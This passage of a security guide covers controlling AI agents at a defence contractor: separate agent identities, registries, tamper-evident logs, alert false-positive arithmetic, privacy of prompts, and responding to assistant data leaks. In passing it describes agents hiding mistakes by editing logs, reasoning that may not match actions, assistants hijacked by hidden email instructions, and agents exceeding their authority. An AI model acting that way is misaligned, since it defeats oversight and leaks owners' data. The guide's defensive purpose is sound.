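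The guidance does not exempt the armed forces, and the NSA encouraged defence organisations to adopt it. The best argument for the military's choice is that refusing to use AI also carries risks when adversaries are using it, and that the Pentagon can test systems and assign staff to watch them on a scale few others can match. A contractor with 1,000 employees does not have the same need or resources, so it should not treat the Pentagon's practice as a precedent. It should keep agents away from the controlled drawings in its laboratory and on its production floor, even if a government-approved cloud is available.

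### What CISA's revised guide leaves out

On September 9, 2026, CISA published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. The revision added material on remote work, visitor screening and hostile departures. Its new AI content covers people using AI to manipulate or deceive employees, for instance with a faked voice, but does not cover AI agents.

*Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) quotes Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, who said that machine accounts and agents often have extensive privileges but "receive far less oversight than human users". SecureWorld warned that organisations relying on the guide for agents will have a blind spot. BeyondTrust and SailPoint, whose executives both raised the issue, sell products that manage machine accounts, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap. Haber's point is still plausible, since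 few firms review a program's permissions as often as an employee's.

CISA's choice is defensible. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the guide sits in the agency's physical security section and covers both violence and data. Its readers include personnel managers, who need to know how to handle a threatening colleague and would have little use for advice on cryptographic keys. CISA had also helped write the five governments' guidance on agents four months earlier. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October CISA joined NIST and the NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents.

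The advice on people and the advice on agents are in different documents for different readers, and neither covers an employee who tells an agent to collect a rival bidder's prices. The personnel manager may see no suspicious behaviour, and the IT department may see an approved agent using approved permissions. Each site has to connect the two departments by deciding who tells whom about an alert.

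### A separate identity for each agent

Many agents work under the login of the employee who started them. The logs then record everything under that person's name, so an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the software deleted a file. The firm also cannot suspend the agent without locking out the employee. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, with a cryptographic key or certificate that proves which agent is making a request.

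A separate identity creates a new danger if the agent has more rights than the people who use it, as in the agencies' example of the firewall logs. The system can prevent this by allowing an action only if the agent and the person instructing it are both entitled to it. For example, if the agent may read the personnel and purchasing folders and the employee may read purchasing and sales, the agent may open only the purchasing folder for that employee.

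Some assistants do not fit this arrangement because they run inside an employee's own session in Word or Outlook. For these, the firm should at least check that the log shows which actions the assistant took.

Every agent also needs a named employee who owns it and answers for its purpose and permissions, with a deputy for when the owner is away. The owner should know the work well enough to notice a wrong result, because a central IT team listed as the owner of 300 agents will notice few errors.

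The firm records these details in a registry, a list of every agent it has approved. An entry for an invoice agent might contain:

- its name and key, and the supplier's model and version
- its owner and deputy
- its purpose, in one sentence
- what it may read, and what it may change or send
- when its credentials expire
- who can stop it during a task, and how
- the date of the next review

The agencies advise denying access to any agent that is missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. An unregistered agent on the network is shadow AI, or possibly an intruder's tool. A registered agent that has stopped running should lose its credentials. The registry also helps the firm spot dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, if an agent that can read visitors' calendar invitations is later allowed to issue door passes, anyone who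 can send an invitation may be able to get a pass, although nobody approved that combination.

Banks have long kept registers of who may sign for what. Neely (2026) argues in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that most firms using AI have no equivalent. The same week, Nadella told a bank's audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

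An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake, and so can an attacker who controls it. The agent should therefore never write the log. The software that carries out its requests should record each one and immediately send a copy to a separate system, where neither the agent nor the people who run it have permission to change anything. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

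The log can also make tampering visible. Each entry includes a short fingerprint, calculated with a standard formula from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the firm should store the latest fingerprint somewhere else every hour.

The agencies also want records of an agent's reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. Nadella calls access to this text "non-negotiable" but warns that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. The firm should treat the reasoning as a lead for investigators and the recorded actions as evidence. If the reasoning describes a backup but the log shows a file going to an unknown address, investigators should rely on the log.

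### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the illustrative firm eventually runs 1,000 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day. Of these million actions, 10 are harmful. Its monitoring software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

9 ÷ (1,000 + 9) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the software raises no alert for 99.9% of harmless actions. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the full-time work of about 11 people. Those reviewers would soon learn that almost every alert is false, and might dismiss the real ones out of habit.

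Ten harmful actions a day is also a pessimistic assumption, and a smaller share of alerts would be real if the agents were safer. With only one harmful action a week, the software would raise roughly 7,800 false alerts for every harmful action it caught.

| Change to the monitoring | False alerts a day | Harmful actions caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
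| A second check that clears 95% of false alerts and wrongly clears 10% of real ones | 50 | 8 | 14% |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Alerts only for the 2% of actions that could do serious harm | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Both a lower false-alarm rate and fewer monitored actions | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The easiest improvement is to raise alerts only on the actions that need an employee's approval, which the firm has already listed. The calculation assumes that all 10 harmful actions are on that list. An agent that gathers documents before sending them would trigger no alert until it tried to send them, so the firm should still log every action.

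A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors built on the same model may misjudge the same action. A better second check uses different evidence, such as whether the employee made a request that day that would explain the action.

Decoys can produce far fewer false alarms. Carl Windsor of the security company Fortinet recommends them to Alger for finding people who are looking for data they should not have. The firm could create a folder of fake bids that no job requires. An invoice agent that opens it is almost certainly off its task. Decoys are much less useful for Copilot, which searches everything the employee can open and would find the folder while answering ordinary questions.

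The agencies suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. With 1,000 false alerts a day among 1,000 agents, each agent would wrongly lose its permissions about once a day, and staff would soon ask for the feature to be turned off. The firm should reserve automatic restriction for signals that rarely produce false alerts, such as opening a decoy or trying to edit the logs.

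Even after these improvements, the software misses at least one harmful action in ten. The firm can prevent some of the resulting losses by making such actions impossible, since blocking a payment doesn't depend on an alert or an analyst.

### Monitoring an assistant also monitors its user

A record of an assistant's activity also includes the questions employees asked it. People ask assistants about an illness, a dispute with a manager or how to word a complaint. An insider-risk team that reads every question learns far more about staff than it would from a list of opened files.

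Suppliers already sell tools that monitor AI prompts for insider risk. Microsoft (2025) announced that its Insider Risk Management product would detect prompts that contain sensitive information or "risky intent", and the feature has since launched. Intent is harder to recognise than a passport number. An engineer who asks how to report a safety violation to a regulator, and which documents to attach, could look much like someone preparing a leak.

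The national minimum standards address this danger by requiring agencies to consult lawyers and privacy officials, protect whistleblowers, tell employees about monitoring and restrict the records to staff who need them. The rules apply to classified work, but the firm can follow the same principles in its ordinary offices. Other laws may require more. If the firm had a German sales office with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, it would normally need the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff.

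Mika Aalto told Alger that fear-based monitoring has not worked and that prompt, friendly correction is better at changing behaviour. Aalto runs Hoxhunt, a company that sells such training, but the point still fits accidental leaks, because an employee who pastes a drawing number into a question usually needs a reminder, not an investigation. Heavy monitoring may also drive staff to personal accounts, where the firm cannot see their activity.

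The firm could record agents' actions routinely but seal the text of employees' questions. Investigators would open it only in response to a specific alert, with the approval of two people from different departments, at least one outside security. This would weaken detection somewhat, since nobody would notice a worrying question that led to no suspicious action.

Deleting the questions quickly would protect privacy better but could destroy evidence. Insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain, according to the research CISA cited, so a 30-day limit would often be too short. Investigators also need the employee's words to tell whether the employee ordered an action or someone hijacked the assistant. The public account of the coding agent on the Pentagon network does not include those instructions. Keeping the questions under seal for six months is a reasonable compromise for ordinary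 offices. The firm should also log each time an investigator opens them and tell staff every year how often that happened.

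## Responding when an assistant has leaked data or exceeded its authority

Even a site with good controls will eventually have an incident, and data spills are common even without AI. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025 at US contractors with classified work. Nearly 60% were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov. Contractors and DCSA had closed 576 of the 815 by September 2025.

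### What the established procedure assumes

The standard US procedure for information spills is control IR-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). It requires an organisation to put someone in charge, identify the information involved, alert the right people, isolate the contaminated system, remove the information from it and look for other systems the information may have reached. The alert must use a channel that wasn't involved in the spill. If the assistant can read mail or transcribe meetings, an email describing the leak may give it another copy of the information, so staff should raise the alarm by phone or in person.

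This works well when somebody emails a secret file to an office PC. An administrator can disconnect the PC, wipe its disk and find out who received the message. NIST's explanation mentions "contaminated storage media" and the people authorised to use the system, and a site can usually identify both. After a leak through a cloud assistant, the contaminated system belongs to the supplier. The site cannot isolate it and may not know which company's servers processed the question.

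An optional part of IR-9 covers briefing people who saw information they were not authorized to see. Briefing them may also be impossible, because Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so nobody at the site can find out whom to brief.

For an assistant, the response can follow these steps:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials. A new password may not be enough if the agent still holds a key or a logged-in session. On a production line, an operator should take manual control first, because a half-finished change can be dangerous.
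2. Copy the conversation, the agent's record of its actions and the network logs before anyone deletes anything.
3. Find out what the assistant opened, which may be more than the employee asked about, and where it sent or saved the results. Replace any password it could read.
4. Notify the owner of the information, who may be a customer or research partner.
5. Delete the stray copies, reverse any unauthorised changes and clear the assistant's memory, which could still contain an attacker's instructions.
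6. Fix the cause, issue narrower credentials and repeat the relevant audit tasks before restoring service.

NIST lists removing the leaked information before looking for other contaminated systems. With an assistant, it is better to look for those systems first, because the conversation may be the only record of where else the information went.

Pausing an agent also may not stop it permanently. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that works in a browser on the company's computers, keeps the cookies that log it in to websites. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, paused tasks and schedules can resume automatically. Turning on the setting that saves a user's Gemini activity also restores access to previously connected apps, so an administrator should disconnect each app separately.

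### Reporting deadlines

The US rules in eCFR's *Reporting requirements* require a contractor that learns of a possible violation involving classified information to immediately open a preliminary inquiry, which includes checking whether the information is classified. If the inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise, the firm must promptly send an initial report to its security agency, usually DCSA. A final report follows the investigation. Because the duty covers suspected compromise, a firm should report an upload of classified information even if no person has read it.

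According to FindLaw, nuclear licensees with clearances have one hour to report a suspected violation of the laws on classified information and 30 days to confirm it in writing. Defence contractors, by comparison, have 72 hours to report cyber incidents. One hour leaves little time to look up the rule, so the site should add the deadline and the phone number to its inventory form.

### Copies that an assistant creates

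Asking an assistant one question about a document can create many copies of the document's contents. The chat history holds the question and answer, and the service may save an attached file separately. The assistant's memory may keep facts from the conversation, and a search index may include any summary the assistant wrote. Copies may also exist in a meeting transcript, a Recall snapshot, the supplier's security logs, a sample taken for human review, and training data.

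A site can delete the copies on its own systems, including Microsoft 365 Copilot's record in the employee's mailbox, unless a retention rule or legal hold prevents it. What happens to the other copies depends on the supplier's terms. The table summarises Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its business counterpart, *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Siri terms come from Apple and predate Siri AI.

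| Service | How long the supplier keeps chats | After the user deletes a chat | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, personal account | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Disappears from saved activity | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years; data in connected apps |
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes them | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Separately saved files; chats already stripped of identity; data OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
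| ChatGPT Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit of 90 days or more | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Backups of saved files, for up to 30 further days; the same exceptions |
| Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes them | Deletion from storage within 30 days | Up to five years in training data, if the user allowed training; flagged chats for up to two years |
| Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit of 30 days or more | Deletion from storage within 30 days | Flagged chats for up to two years; feedback for five years |
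| Siri requests on Apple's ordinary servers | Up to two years | No link to the user's account | Reviewed samples for longer, if the user agreed to share recordings |

Business accounts may store as much data as personal ones, but the employer can find, export and delete the chats, and the supplier does not normally train on them. OpenAI says it does not train on data from its Business and Enterprise plans by default. With a personal account, only the employee can delete anything. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover its coding agent when someone uses it through a personal plan, as the Accenture contractor reportedly did.

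Some obvious administrative actions do not delete data. Removing an employee from a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace leaves their chats under the normal retention policy (OpenAI, *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*). Disconnecting an app stops future access, but conversations that already used its data remain (OpenAI, *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*).

An administrator who reacts to a leak by shortening the retention period in Claude Enterprise can destroy evidence, because the service schedules all data older than the new limit for permanent deletion as soon as the change is saved (Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*). In ChatGPT Enterprise, some temporary files can expire after 48 hours, and deleted files disappear from the interface that compliance staff use to export records. Compliance staff therefore have to export the records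 on the first day.

### Which deletions a site can confirm

A site can check that a conversation has been deleted from the account, but not from the supplier's storage and backups. It can ask the supplier to confirm deletion in writing, which is useful evidence of diligence but doesn't prove that the data is gone. Courts can also override a deletion promise. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

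Some copies of leaked data are practically impossible to delete. Deleting a Gemini chat does not remove a copy that a reviewer has already read. To protect users' privacy, Apple links Siri's request history to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so the firm has no obvious way to have one employee's request found and deleted. Requests that Apple handles through Private Cloud Compute should leave no copy there, but the phone may still have one. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) reported before release that the new Siri app would let users choose how long it kept conversations, so an investigator should check that setting.

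Leaked data is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. Anthropic states that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove the data from models already trained on it. A model is unlikely to reproduce a page it saw only once, though nobody can guarantee that it won't. For very sensitive information, the owner should assume that a copy survives and decide what to change, such as an access code or the date of a test.

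### Telling an employee's action from an agent's

Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does on their behalf. That may settle responsibility between the user and Google, but an employer still has to decide whether the employee did anything wrong. The final report on a compromise of classified information must give the full name and social security number of the person primarily responsible and indicate whether the incident involved deliberate disregard of the rules, negligence or a pattern of carelessness. None of these categories fits software, and an investigator may be tempted to name the account holder.

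If the employee and the agent share an account, the account name in a log doesn't show which of them acted. Investigators need the employee's instructions, the agent's record of its steps and whatever the agent read beforehand. Google collects information about the steps Gemini takes, including the model's "thinking steps", but the employer may need the employee's help to get it. Other records can also show whether the employee or the agent acted. An agent running on Google's computers should appear in a website's sign-in log under a different internet address from the employee's laptop, and a badge record may show that the employee was in a meeting at the time.

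The speed of file access is weak evidence of whether a person or an assistant was responsible. If an account opens 400 files in ten minutes, or one every 1.5 seconds, a person was clearly not reading them. But a person can copy a whole folder with one command, or tell an agent to do it.

Suppose the log shows that an employee's account emailed a bid to a competitor. If the employee told the assistant to send it there, the employee is responsible. If the employee asked the assistant to send the bid to everyone in a conversation and overlooked the competitor's address, the cause was probably carelessness. If the assistant had just read an email with hidden instructions to send the bid, an outsider probably hijacked the assistant. Investigators should still check where that email came from, because a dishonest employee could have planted it as an excuse. If nobody gave such an instruction, the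 assistant exceeded its authority, and the firm should find out who allowed it to send external mail.

This matters for discipline because rules in the eCFR require contractors to have a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break them. An employee whose agent was hijacked may deserve no penalty. In criminal cases, US prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant acted wilfully in leaking classified information or breaking export law. Without logs, a guilty person can more easily blame the assistant, and an innocent person has more trouble showing that the assistant was responsible. Civil penalties for export violations generally do not require intent, so the firm can be liable even if nobody meant to break the law.

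The firm should keep a record of who handles the logs. If there is not enough evidence to determine who acted, the report should state that. Giving each agent its own identity would prevent much of this uncertainty.

### The first day after a leak from the laboratory

At 9:10 a.m., an engineer in the illustrative firm's laboratory uses a personal Android phone to photograph an export-controlled drawing on a monitor. The engineer asks Gemini to summarise the tolerances, then realises the mistake and reports it at 10:00. The drawing belongs to a military contract but is not classified.

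| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Engineer | Phones the security officer and leaves the chat and photo untouched |
| 10:05 | Security officer | Takes charge, starts a written record and asks the engineer to put the phone in flight mode, so the photo stops uploading |
| 10:30 | IT security officer | With the engineer's written consent, records the Gemini settings and connected apps, and exports the conversation to a laptop reserved for the incident |
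| 11:00 | Export compliance officer | Confirms which export rules and contract cover the drawing, and that it is not classified |
| 13:00 | Lawyer and export compliance officer | Tell the customer's contracting officer and start preparing the reports to the government |
| 15:00 | Engineer and IT security officer | With the lawyer's agreement, delete the chat, the photo, its online backup and any saved summary, then empty the trash folders |
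| 16:00 | Security officer and personnel manager | Interview the engineer and check which rules and training applied |
| 17:00 | Security officer | Sends Google written questions and assigns the next day's work |

The firm needs the engineer's consent because it owns neither the phone nor the account. If the engineer refuses, the firm can ask Google to preserve the data, but it may need a court order to get a copy. The exported conversation contains the drawing, so the laptop now needs the same protection as the laboratory's own computers.

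The firm should ask Google where it processed the photo and whether a reviewer has seen the chat, though Google may be unable to tell once it has separated the chat from the account. Deleting the chat within six hours reduces the chance that a reviewer will see it but does not rule it out.

This may not count as a cyber incident under the defence contract clause, since nobody broke into the firm's network. The firm should still report it within 72 hours of the engineer's call, because an unnecessary report does little harm and a missing one could put its contracts at risk. If the drawing falls under ITAR, the State Department encourages firms to disclose possible violations voluntarily and may reduce the penalty for those that do. The firm must disclose a possible violation if it has reason to know that the data went to an embargoed country such as China. It does not need to prove that a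 foreign national read the drawing before making any of these reports, so it should not wait for Google's answer.

If the engineer had instead asked Gemini to carry out a task in another app while the drawing was visible on the phone, the drawing would have reached the same servers without the engineer choosing to send it. During such tasks, Gemini takes screenshots of whatever the app shows, and reviewers may see them if saved activity is on. The exported conversation would show whether the engineer sent the drawing or Gemini captured it.

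In the actual case, the engineer was careless but reported the mistake within an hour. A written warning and retraining would be proportionate for a first incident. Dismissal would probably teach the other 199 people in the laboratory to delete evidence and keep quiet. The engineer can return to work the next morning, after checking any tolerances taken from Gemini's summary against the drawing itself. The security officer should also ask whether colleagues use their phones in the same way, because the firm's network logs will not show uploads over a mobile connection.
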